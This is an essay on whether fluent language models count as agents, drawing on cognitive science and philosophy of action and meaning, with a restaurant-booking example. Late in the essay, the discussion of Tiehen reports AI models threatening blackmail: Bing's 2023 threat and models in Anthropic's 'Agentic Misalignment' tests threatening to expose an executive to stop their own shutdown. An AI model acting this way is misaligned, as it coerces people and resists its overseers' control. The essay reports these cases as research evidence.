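# Fluency and Agency in Language Models

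## What fluency and agency are, and what the dispute is about

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. They do this so well that people readily talk to them as they talk to each other, and describe them as meaning, wanting and doing things. Many philosophers think this is a mistake. They argue that producing fluent language does not make a system an agent, something with the capacity to act. The dispute involves old questions about meaning and intention, as well as facts about engineering that keep changing.

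Suppose a user types "Book a table for two at eight" and receives the reply "It's booked." A hotel concierge might write this after calling the restaurant, to report what she did. She means the user to believe her, and she will have to explain herself if there is no table. A language model with no tools can produce the same reply without contacting any restaurant, because requests like this one often end that way in the text it learned from. A model with access to a reservation service can send the party size and time, receive a confirmation code, and output "It's booked." The user then has a table, but people disagree about whether the model booked it in the sense that the concierge did.

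Fluency means producing language that is grammatical, coherent and suited to its context, regardless of how it is produced. The three replies are equally fluent. They differ in agency, and how much they differ depends on what acting requires.

### Form, function and the brain

A distinction from cognitive science helps separate fluency from related abilities. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues divide linguistic competence into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, such as knowing that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, or that "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" takes "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. It also includes a fair amount of meaning, such as which words fit which slots and how their meanings combine. Functional competence is using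 language to get things done in the world, and it depends on capacities that aren't specific to language. They single out formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as it unfolds, and social reasoning.

Fluency requires a little functional competence as well as command of grammar. The reply "It's booked" is both grammatical and apt, and a system that could not tell a request from a question would not reliably produce it.

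The split has a basis in the brain. A set of connected areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, responds when people listen to, read or compose sentences. In the imaging studies that Mahowald and colleagues review, the same areas do not respond when people do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or work out what somebody else is thinking. Scans cannot show that thinking would survive without language, so researchers also study people with aphasia, a loss of language that typically follows a stroke. People with global aphasia, the most severe form, have little more than a handful of words, yet some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and handle complicated social situations. In semantic dementia, by contrast, people keep the ability to speak but lose knowledge of facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when the test uses only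 pictures. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, call this pattern a double dissociation. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) proposes that the language system builds a shallow representation of a sentence and exports it to other brain systems for deeper understanding.

The evidence from aphasia is more mixed than this suggests. The review *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* describes studies in which Baldo and coworkers gave stroke patients card-sorting tasks and visual puzzles. Patients with worse language scores did worse, and people with aphasia had disproportionate trouble with the puzzles that required relational reasoning. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* attributes the disagreement to the choice of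 patients. On this view, the people who reason well despite "severe aphasia" have mostly lost grammar, but they can still match words to pictures and may still have inner speech. People who cannot produce meaningful language at all are rarer, and they reason poorly.

This objection has some merit. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* bases its "not required" claim on two people with global aphasia. Both fit the description, as they were severely agrammatic and couldn't name a single picture aloud but were good at matching words to pictures. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of Thought is not Language*, make the case from formal logic instead. According to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*, Kean's group combined scans with tests of two people who had extensive left-hemisphere damage,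 to settle a causal question that scans leave open. Two people is still a small sample. A good deal of thought seems to survive the loss of grammar, but it is less clear whether it survives the loss of words.

The neuroscience also gives only limited support to the argument about machines. It makes it credible that language and thought are separable, and a chess player with aphasia is an example of an agent without fluency. But the objection depends on the reverse case, fluency without agency. Semantic dementia does not provide one, because a person who has forgotten the colour of pumpkins still wants food and goes to get it. No patient in these studies is fluent without being an agent, so if language models are, they are a new kind of case.

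Mahowald and colleagues used their distinction between form and function to assess the models of 2024. The models did well on form. One model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears scored 86% on BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, where people score 89%. The models were less consistent on function. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but not three-digit ones, and models produced sequences like "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Some researchers claimed that models could work out what a character in a story falsely believes, but others brought the scores below chance with simple controls, such as having someone tell the character the truth.

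That verdict is out of date. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) describe "reasoning models" that spend extra computation on working through a task before answering, and coding and computer-use agents already at work in software engineering, research and business. Tests on three-digit sums are no guide to what these systems can do. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) still defended the older judgement, holding that functional abilities remain limited "even at the largest scales", partly because people acquire theirs over a lifetime of embodied, social encounters. That may be a good account of people, but the claim about models has become much harder to defend. Mahowald and colleagues were careful to say that they were not ruling out functional competence in language-based models.

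The distinction has held up better than the verdict, because models still acquire the two competences at different times. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) followed an open model, OLMo 2, through its training. The model passed 80% on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, within 25 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on false-belief stories, and even then its results were erratic. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found that the model it tracked began producing well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens, with no matching jump in mathematics or common sense. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) found that small models trained on about as much text as a human encounters learn where "let alone" can go in a sentence without learning what it implies. These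 results are about learning from text and don't show what later training adds.

Functional competence is also different from agency. Its definition includes both using language to accomplish goals and the skills this requires, but researchers mostly test the skills. A model with no tools could pass every test of reasoning and social inference and still be unable to book the couple a table at a restaurant.

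### Grades of agency

Asking whether a thing is or isn't an agent turns out to be a poor way to begin. Chai and Railton list seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Representation: detecting and representing the environment, its own state and the behaviours open to it.
2. Goal-directedness: having goals, or a way of valuing outcomes, and spending resources on them.
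3. Expectation: assigning expected values to the available behaviours.
4. Decision-making: selecting a behaviour and starting it.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing when results differ from expectations, and revising the expectations.
7. Autonomy: doing all this more or less without outside control.

The result is a profile, a point in a seven-dimensional space, and profiles need not fall into a single ranking. A sponge larva scores low. It cannot plan, but it swims toward light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum that maps a room and checks the dust has a similar profile. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, so long as one remembers how limited its profile is. They do deny that a grain of sand in a current is an agent, even if it happens to trace the same path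 as the larva. Higher profiles include episodic memory, joint planning, self-reflection and regulating oneself by norms.

Their own example resembles the restaurant booking. A person asks a system built on GPT-4 to buy a cinema ticket for the evening, and without further prompting it looks up showtimes and reviews, considers the person's tastes and buys the ticket. They contrast this with a bare language model, which they say has "no inherent capacity to act except in response to prompts".

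Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses five dimensions of agency, two of which matter especially for language models. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's mediation. Intentionality, in Dung's use, is the ability to act for reasons, though in philosophy the word also commonly means the property of being about something. Philosophers have traditionally called an action intentional if it is done for a reason, usually one that the agent's beliefs and desires explain. Dung holds that an agent can act intentionally if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, and leaves open whether something less demanding would also be enough.

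Dung argues that a system must have a goal, at least in a minimal sense, to be an agent at all. A system has a goal in this sense if ascribing the goal helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. This standard is very low, and chess programs and bacteria both meet it. A pocket calculator does not, because there is no state it keeps seeking out.

Dung discusses language models without tools directly. Extending the same tests to a model with a booking tool gives roughly this:

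| Dimension | Concierge | Model without tools | Model with a booking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Wants the couple to have a table | Minimal; the useful goal to ascribe is accurate text prediction | At least minimal; more if it tries half past eight when eight is full |
| Autonomy | Can start unasked | Waits for a prompt | Waits for a prompt, then may run many steps |
| Efficacy | Gets the table | None; a human must act on the text | Gets the table |
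| Planning | Days or months ahead | Little beyond the conversation | Depends on its training and memory |
| Intentionality | Acts for reasons and can reflect on them | In dispute | In dispute |

On this account, even the model without tools is an agent of a very low grade, but the row on goals shows that the goal that best explains its output is continuing text, which has nothing to do with the couple's dinner. The two models could be the same neural network. Most of what separates them is efficacy, which comes from software around the network. So one can credit the agency to the whole system, or one can say that the software added reach without changing whatever makes the concierge an agent. Most philosophers who press the objection are disputing the last row, not the classification of the vacuum cleaner.

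### Where a fluent model comes from

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a neural network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the network's parameters, of which there may be billions, to reduce the error. This produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. After "Book a table for two at eight" it might produce a waiter's reply, or the next line of a phrasebook. To adjust the model with human feedback, developers have people compare pairs of outputs, then use reinforcement learning to shift the model toward the kind they prefer. A rater who cannot see the restaurant's reservations may well prefer "It's booked" to an honest refusal. Outcome training also uses reinforcement learning, but bases the reward on the results of the model's outputs, such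 as whether the program ran, whether the sum was right, or in principle whether the table was booked. Developers can also connect the model to tools. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the surrounding code a harness. It builds the prompts, passes the model's requests to outside software, feeds back the results and repeats these steps until the task is complete. For van Duijn and colleagues, an agent must also use feedback from its actions to adapt what it does, so a model that outputs "It's booked" whatever the reservation service returns would not count.

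### Three claims in one objection

The insufficiency objection is the claim that fluent language use does not by itself make a system an agent. People who invoke it tend to conflate three claims. The most modest is that fluency does not *entail* agency, so something could be fluent without being an agent. The second is that learning a system is fluent should raise one's confidence in its agency only slightly. The boldest is that present models are not agents.

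The verdict that present models are not agents, if true, would establish that fluency does not entail agency, since present models are certainly fluent and one fluent non-agent is enough for a counterexample. But the lack of entailment would not establish the verdict. Speaking Portuguese does not make anyone Brazilian, yet most people who speak it are. Suppose the model with the booking tool keeps the couple's dinner as its goal, checks what the reservation service returns, and tries another time when the first is full, and suppose that this is enough for a meaningful degree of agency. Then the verdict is false, because a present system is an agent. Fluency still does not entail agency, because the system was an agent by virtue of pursuing the reservation, and a model without tools can produce the same two words without pursuing anything of the kind.

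The verdict also has to specify a grade of agency before anyone can assess it. It is probably false at the level of the sponge larva, and an open question at the level of the concierge. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence that these systems genuinely have the forms of agency people ascribe to them in certain contexts. That conclusion is more careful and weaker than the verdict, because lacking strong evidence for agency is different from having evidence against it.

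As for the claim about evidence, it has a simple mathematical form. Write F for "the system replies fluently" and A for "the system is an agent". Bayes' theorem gives

P(A | F) / P(not-A | F) = [P(A) / P(not-A)] × [P(F | A) / P(F | not-A)].

The last factor, which fluency contributes, is how much more often agents reply sensibly than non-agents do. When Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to test machines by conversation, hardly anything except a person could hold one. If an agent replies sensibly nine times in ten and a non-agent once in a million, a sensible reply multiplies the odds of agency by 900,000. If non-agents reply sensibly as often as agents do, the factor is one and the reply is no evidence of agency. Mahowald and colleagues raise a similar concern when they warn against inferring "good at thought" from "good at language", a habit that led people to credit even Eliza, a 1960s chatbot,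 with intelligence.

We can't estimate P(F | not-A) from today's models without first deciding that they are not agents, which is the point in dispute. The way developers train the models gives better support for the claim. Pretraining rewards predicting the likely next token whether or not the system has any further goal, so we should expect fluent output either way. This weakens fluency as evidence of agency, but not other evidence, such as what a system does when the restaurant is full.

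One reply is that even if fluent output has no meaning or agency of its own, fluency is still practice in a skill that can grow into meaningful speech once perception, action and correction provide something to check the words against.

People care about the answer partly because it affects whom to blame. If the couple arrive at eight and there is no table, the concierge owes them an apology, and they can reasonably ask why she told them what she did. With a model, people might instead blame the developer, or the user who trusted it, and how fair that is seems to depend on whether the model did anything. Chai and Railton think accountability may not require a mind like ours. Courts and regulators already fine corporations, strip them of certification and break them up, though nobody supposes that a corporation has a unified psyche or moral emotions. Whether a being has moral status, meaning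 that it matters for its own sake, is a separate issue. Dung reports that the dominant view ties moral status to sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experience, but several philosophers now think some form of agency might suffice without it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) takes language agents, which are language models set up to observe, reflect and plan, as the strongest case that existing AI systems have wellbeing, meaning that things can go better or worse for them. If that is even possible, the grade of agency matters a great deal. Minimal goal-directedness cannot be enough, or bacteria would have moral status. A likelier candidate, which Dung discusses without endorsing, is the capacity to reflect on one's interests and take them up as one's own.

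## The objection that speaking requires intentions and commitments

The concierge wrote "It's booked" on purpose. If there is no table, the couple can ask her why she wrote it, and "it just seemed like the next thing to write" would be a bizarre answer from her, though it might be close to the truth for a language model. Philosophers who raise the insufficiency objection think this difference matters more than any difference in skill. They explain it with ideas from the philosophy of action about doing something for a reason, and from the philosophy of language about meaning something by one's words.

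### Acting for a reason

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, holds that an action is intentional if we can properly ask the agent "Why are you doing that?", in the sense of "why" that calls for a reason for acting. Someone who knocks a cup off the table can explain that a noise startled her, but being startled wasn't her reason for doing it. If she says "I didn't know I was doing that", the question doesn't apply. It still applies if she says "For no particular reason", because she accepts the question and just has no reason to give. But Anscombe thinks that if this were the only answer anyone ever gave, there would be no such question, and no intentional action either. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls Anscombe's approach "strikingly social".

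Suppose the couple apply the test to the model without tools by asking why it wrote "It's booked". It may well output "Because you wanted a table at eight", which is a good reason. But a system that continues conversations aptly will continue this one aptly too, so the answer shows only that the model is fluent. Anscombe also expects an agent to know what she is doing without having to look, and to be constrained by her reasons. If she claims to do one thing in order to bring about another, she can't ignore someone who points out that it won't work. If the couple tell the concierge that typing a message does not reserve a table, she has to phone the restaurant or stop claiming that she is getting them a table. The model can output an apology, but it can't call the restaurant.

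Anscombe also imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if the man's list includes butter and he doesn't buy any, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas if the detective's list includes butter the man didn't buy, the mistake is in the list. Pretraining makes a base model resemble the detective, since any mismatch with the text is a mistake in the prediction. On this comparison, a base model's "It's booked" is part of a record of how such exchanges go, and nobody is using it as a list of things to do. The comparison doesn't automatically apply to models that developers have rewarded for booking the table.

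Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) holds that understanding what it is to act for a reason also requires the ordinary notion of cause. His main argument, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, is that people have many reasons for doing what they do but act on only one of them. The concierge may like the couple, want a tip and fear her manager. If she calls only because the manager is watching, the tip is not why she called, even though it would have been a good reason. Davidson explains this by saying that her fear caused her to call and her hope of a tip did not. For him, a reason consists of a "pro-attitude", such as wanting or valuing something, and a belief that the action is a way of getting it.

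The belief and desire must also cause the action in the right way. Suppose a waiter wants to spill wine on a rude customer and believes that a shaky hand would do it. If the thought makes him so nervous that his hand shakes and the wine spills, his belief and desire caused the spill, but he didn't spill it intentionally. In 1963 Davidson hoped to give sufficient conditions for intentional action, but ten years later he concluded that nobody could do so without using the notion of intention itself. So even for people, there is no list of such conditions that an engineer could use to test a neural network.

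According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most later work follows Davidson's mature view that intention is a mental state, though philosophers inspired by Anscombe have recently resisted this. Critics of language models usually argue in Davidson's terms, saying that models lack the mental states that would have to cause their words. This is plausible for the model without tools, since nothing that led to "It's booked" involved a particular table. It is less obvious for the model with the booking service. A confirmation code led to its reply, and a refusal would have led to a different one, so something in the system plays part of the role of a belief. But Davidson's view also requires a desire, and it is unclear what in the system plays the role of wanting the couple to have dinner.

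### Meaning something by it

Paul Grice, in a 1957 paper called *Meaning*, tied what a speaker means to what she intends her audience to think. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, sets out the analysis as a nest of three intentions. For the concierge to mean that the couple have a table, she must intend:

1. that they come to believe they have one;
2. that they recognise that she intends them to believe it;
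3. that this recognition is part of the reason they believe it.

The last clause separates telling people something from merely letting them find out. If the concierge had left the restaurant's confirmation slip where the couple would notice it, she would have intended them to believe they had a table, but they would believe it because of the slip. Leighton's own example is someone who shouts "Fire!" because of a nervous tic. The audience may still run for the doors, but on Grice's view the person meant nothing by it.

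Leighton also points out that people confuse different things called "intention". A communicative intention is the nested structure described above. An ordinary intention is any plan, such as meaning to finish a paper tonight. Intentionality, despite the name, is the property of being about something. Showing that models have no communicative intentions wouldn't show that they have no goals, let alone that their outputs aren't about anything. Much of the literature is easier to follow if the reader keeps track of which of these a critic is denying.

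J. L. Austin, in lectures published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*, distinguished several kinds of act involved in speaking. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, explains the more basic ones with a Swahili sentence, "Mbwa anabweka". Green can utter it without knowing what it means. If he is sensitive to its grammar, with the noun before the verb, he performs a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a language. If he also understands that the sentence means the dog barks, he performs a locutionary act, and others can report that he said *that* the dog barks. He still hasn't committed himself to there being a barking dog, just as actors don't vouch for what they say on stage. When he does commit himself, by claiming, reporting or warning, he performs an illocutionary act, which is what most philosophers mean by a speech act. A perlocutionary act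 is what a speaker brings about by speaking, such as reassuring somebody or scaring them off.

The concierge does all of these when she says "It's booked". She produces an English sentence, says that the table is reserved, reports it as fact, and gets the couple to stop looking at other restaurants and order a taxi. The model without tools produces the same sentence, and the couple respond in the same way. The sentence and its effect on the couple therefore do little to settle the dispute, which is about whether the model reported anything, as the concierge did.

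Reporting matters because it gives other people rights. The couple, for example, may hold the concierge to what she told them. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that assertions, promises and orders always create commitments on one side and entitlements on the other. Löhr doesn't think we can close the responsibility gap by treating a chatbot as someone else's proxy, and concludes that either chatbots don't speak at all or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility to cover them.

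### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

The recent arguments against models build on three older ones. John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), imagined a man locked in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers that a native speaker could have written. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough to make a computer understand Chinese either, because the computer also only manipulates symbols by rule.

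Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more definitions, never to the things the words are about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), adapted the problem to language models with a thought experiment. An octopus taps the undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands, learns the patterns in their messages, and starts replying as one of them. It can keep up small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't give a useful answer because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

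The octopus and dictionary arguments concern a lack of contact with the world, which cameras, tools or a body might fix. Searle's argument can't be answered this way, because he would say that a camera connected to the room just gives the man more symbols. Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail to give useful advice in a novel emergency, but models now give sensible advice in such cases. Someone who still agrees with Bender and Koller about meaning has to say that the advice is good but that the model means nothing by it.

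### Are the outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, say exactly that. Their argument runs:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had the right intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models don't have the right intentions and attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

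Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the need for intentions with cases of ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they naturally assume she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call her statement false, and this suggests that her intention fixed its meaning even though every cue pointed to the cricket bat.

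"It's booked" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the restaurant is holding a table for the couple, or that somebody else has taken the slot. The concierge means one or the other, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that nothing settles which meaning applies when the model without tools produces the sentence. The couple pick the reading that makes sense and supply what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an ersatz meaning, as a person might on finding an ant's trail in the sand shaped like an English sentence.

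Ambiguous sentences are too narrow a basis for a claim about every output, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye generalise their argument. They argue that sounds and marks have no meaning of their own and that conventions about them are arbitrary, so a speaker has to adopt one set of conventions. A person who says "There is something in the boot" may mean a car or a piece of footwear, depending on whether she is speaking British or Canadian English. To avoid crediting toddlers with theories of convention, Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only *implicit* attitudes. An implicit belief about a word is an internal unit that corresponds to the word and models its contribution to meaning. An implicit intention is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. If Sita's thought of a flying mammal leads her to say "bat", she has an implicit intention.

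This helps with the toddlers, but it also makes the requirement easier for machines to meet, so the objection depends heavily on the evidence that models don't meet it. Some of that evidence is weak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model encodes "bat" in a single vector (a list of numbers) whichever meaning is intended. That is true of the input vector. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, then passes it through many layers, each of which adjusts it in light of the surrounding words, so the vector for "bat" after "cricket" ends up different from the one after "cave". Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that tokens don't correspond to units of meaning, but neither do speech sounds, and children still find words in them.

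They add that because models learn to predict tokens "from start to finish", the only intention a model could have is to predict the next one. This describes pretraining but not reinforcement learning, where the model has no correct token to match.

Another of their points is stronger. When Sita answers a question, she may choose among many wordings, but they all express the same belief. A model picks tokens partly at random, so it can give contradictory answers to the same question. If the model without tools outputs "It's booked" on one run and "I'm unable to make reservations" on the next, it is hard to see what single belief either reply could express. But this objection applies to particular systems, and we can test for the problem by running them repeatedly. The objection wouldn't apply to a model that has a booking tool and reports success if and only if the confirmation arrives. Its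 reply also wouldn't be ambiguous in the way described above, because the state that produces "It's booked" would correlate with having a table and not with a full restaurant.

In a deeper argument, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine English*, a language with the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings. If the training text had exactly the same statistics, a model trained on English* would end up with the same parameters and outputs as one trained on English. So, they argue, models are sensitive to patterns that accompany meaning and not to meaning itself. But the same reasoning applies to people. If every signal reaching Sita's brain stayed the same while the causes of those signals changed, she would still say the same sentences. Few would conclude that her words are meaningless, and many philosophers of language conclude instead that what words mean depends partly on things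 outside the speaker's head. If they are right, looking inside a model can't settle whether its words have meaning.

So the claim that models lack even implicit intentions is not established. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definitions, it depends on whether anything inside a model corresponds systematically to restaurants and tables and helps produce its sentences about them, which has to be tested by experiment.

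### Causes and other minds

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, doesn't deny that models have intentions. He takes no stand on it, and he is happy to grant that "It is raining" has its usual conventional meaning when a model produces it. He denies that models can have intentions *about minds*, which Grice's analysis requires. Laid out in steps:

1. Language models cannot learn or understand causal relations.
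2. Theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states and use them to explain behaviour, is a grasp of a causal theory ("fear causes flight").
3. So language models lack theory of mind.
4. Speech acts require intentions, or at least objectives, about the hearer's mental states, and so require theory of mind.
5. So language models cannot perform speech acts.

The claim about causes comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who arranges questions on a ladder. The lowest rung covers associations, such as the probability of rain given that people have been praying for it, written P(rain | prayer). The middle rung covers interventions, such as the probability of rain if someone *makes* people pray, written P(rain | do(prayer)). The top rung covers counterfactuals, which are about what would have happened otherwise. Tiehen's example comes from church records in Murcia, Spain, from 1600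 to 1836. Rain on a given day was 71% more likely if the local church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think drought explains this, since a long dry spell leads people to pray and also tends to end in rain.

If drought (D) is the only common cause, the two quantities differ like this:

P(rain | prayer) = Σ P(rain | prayer, D) × P(D | prayer)

P(rain | do(prayer)) = Σ P(rain | prayer, D) × P(D)

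Both sums run over drought and no drought. In the upper line, the weights come from days when people prayed, which are mostly drought days. In the lower line, they come from all days, because ordering a church to pray doesn't change the weather. We can't tell from the records alone whether prayer brings rain or drought brings both prayer and rain. Pearl concludes that nobody can learn causes from associations without some causal assumptions. Tiehen adds that language models learn only associations and start with no such assumptions.

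On this argument, if "pain" means roughly the state that is caused by injury and causes anxiety, nobody can have the concept without understanding causation. And a system with no concept of belief can't intend the couple to believe they have a table.

Tiehen admits that the claim about causes is controversial and mostly takes it for granted. This claim is the weakest part of the argument. Pearl's point is about data in which nobody intervened, but text is full of people reporting what they did and what happened next. They took the pill and the headache went away, or they changed a line of code and the program crashed. Text also contains many plain statements about what causes what, including the statement that praying doesn't cause rain in Murcia. The limit applies even less to a model that acts. A coding agent that edits a line and reruns the program intervenes and observes the result, and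 outcome training rewards the edits that work.

Direct tests support the same conclusion, with some qualifications. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models a text version of a task from child psychology, in which the participant puts objects on a machine to find out which ones turn it on. The models reliably worked out the rule when any one of the right objects was enough, but struggled when two were needed together. Human adults show a similar bias. The models' causal reasoning is imperfect, but it is hard to say they have none. Results on theory of mind itself are less favourable to models, at least early in training, as OLMo 2's erratic scores on false-belief stories showed.

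Tiehen offers an explanation for why models do well on such tests. Children have to infer other people's mental states as causes of behaviour because those states are hidden. In the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", however, the word "pain" is as easy to see as the word "crying", so a model can learn how the words go together without a theory of the mental states. He says it would count against his view if a model lied, pleaded and threatened to get what it wanted, because a system with theory of mind should use it in these ways. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced a threat to blackmail the philosopher Seth Lazar, but Tiehen dismisses the episode because the chatbot did nothing to follow up and the threat served no evident goal.

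Later evidence from Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments is harder to dismiss. Models with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive was planning to shut them down and that he was having an affair. Several models, in most of their runs, sent him a message threatening to expose the affair unless he called off the shutdown. The scenario was designed to leave few other ways out, so it doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use, and Tiehen asked for something regular. But these threats had a goal, and they depended on what this particular executive would want to keep secret.

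Tiehen could reply that predicting the effects of interventions well isn't the same as *understanding* causation. He may be right, but Pearl's result wouldn't support that reply. It concerns what a system can work out from certain data, and a system that predicts the effects of interventions has somehow worked them out. Tiehen would need a different argument that the system still lacks something, one closer to Searle's.

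The remaining steps can still hold, because they are about what speech acts require. But Tiehen acknowledges that he assumes, without arguing for it, that a speaker must represent other people's mental states. On a rival view, asserting something is just expressing one's belief, which a creature could do without having the concept of belief.

### Owning what one says

The concierge doesn't only affect what the couple think. She also answers for it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, makes this the centre of the objection:

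1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, meaning that an agent's actions express commitments it can justify or take back.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to recognise one's actions as one's own.
3. Such agency is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems based on transformers have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that capacity.
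5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality is intrinsic if it doesn't depend on an outside interpreter, and derived if it does. Keshet contrasts a woman who sees a dog in a yard with a thermometer that reads 22°C. Her thought is about the dog whether or not anyone reads her mind, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. The reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning. When the model without tools outputs "It's booked" and no table has been booked, Keshet would class the model with the thermometer, because nothing in it took the table to be booked and so nothing in it was mistaken.

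His title refers to how models select words. At each step the network gives every token *i* a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

It then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature T controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable tokens. With T near zero, the draw nearly always yields the top token, and a higher T gives the others a greater chance. The same request can therefore lead to "It's booked" today and "Done!" tomorrow. Keshet argues that this isn't choosing, because a random draw introduces uncertainty but doesn't make anybody the author of the result. He is surely right, and hardly any defender of machine agency disagrees. But the randomness doesn't count against agency either, since setting the temperature to zero removes it without changing what else the system has or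 lacks.

Keshet also says that sampling happens only when people use the model, so the model learns "without autonomous generation or iterative self-correction". This is true of pretraining, which feeds the model the real text at every step and never its own output, but not of outcome training, in which the model learns from replies it has sampled itself. The error matters because Keshet means his argument to cover reasoning models, which developers commonly train by reinforcement learning on sampled answers.

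Keshet can no longer say that a model's competence comes only from statistical regularities in language, since a reward for booking a table that really exists depends on the restaurant as well as the wording. It is also harder to say flatly that such a system is unresponsive to reasons. If it tries half past eight when eight is full, the lack of a table changes what it does in a sensible way. Keshet can still require that meaning exist *for the system* and that the system own its acts, and rewarding a model for successful bookings doesn't obviously meet either requirement.

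But he doesn't quite show that they are absent. His main evidence is a description of the mechanism, in which tokens go in and probabilities come out. That description doesn't mention endorsement or commitment, but neither would a description of neurons at the same level. He allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so he needs to explain why this physical process can't provide one. He relies on Searle and Harnad for that explanation, so any problems with their arguments also affect his. His most concrete evidence is behavioural. A model may insist that people ought to keep promises, then produce an excuse for breaking one, with no capacity to reconcile the two or to treat either as binding. This is a real weakness where it occurs, and people can test for it, but it is also fairly common among people, who are still responsible for what they say.

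Even a sound version of Keshet's argument would rule out only one grade of agency. A dog that steals a sausage acts, though nobody thinks it has done moral wrong, and Anscombe devotes a section of her book to intention in animals. Keshet denies that models have the grade of agency that makes the concierge owe the couple an apology, but models without it could still have simpler purposes.

### Words without a speaker

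Even if the critics are right that models have no communicative intentions, it doesn't follow that their words are meaningless, because what a word means doesn't depend on any one speaker. Green separates *linguistic meaning*, what words conventionally mean in a community, from *speaker meaning*, what somebody is trying to get across. "Crepuscular" means active at dawn and dusk even though most English speakers don't know that. "Beg the question" once meant only to assume what is in dispute. It now also means to raise the question because enough people misused it that way, and no single person's intention could have made that change.

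Green applies Austin's lowest layer to models. A phatic act requires sensitivity to grammar but not understanding. Results on tests like BLiMP show that language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that what look like words in their output really are words with their ordinary meanings. Grammar strongly influences how a model produces "It's booked", which separates models from the ant in the sand. Dust that happens to settle in the shape of "Mbwa anabweka" contains no words, because grammar had nothing to do with how it settled. Green leaves open whether models can perform locutionary or illocutionary acts.

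His reply to the problem of ambiguity is, more or less, to accept it. If the training text uses "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Onassis, then the name is ambiguous when a model produces it. Context will often settle which man the sentence is about, but sometimes nothing will. People say ambiguous things without noticing, and we don't conclude that they have said nothing. This seems a better response to "bat" and "booked" than declaring every output meaningless, though it means accepting that a human speaker would sometimes have settled something that a model leaves open.

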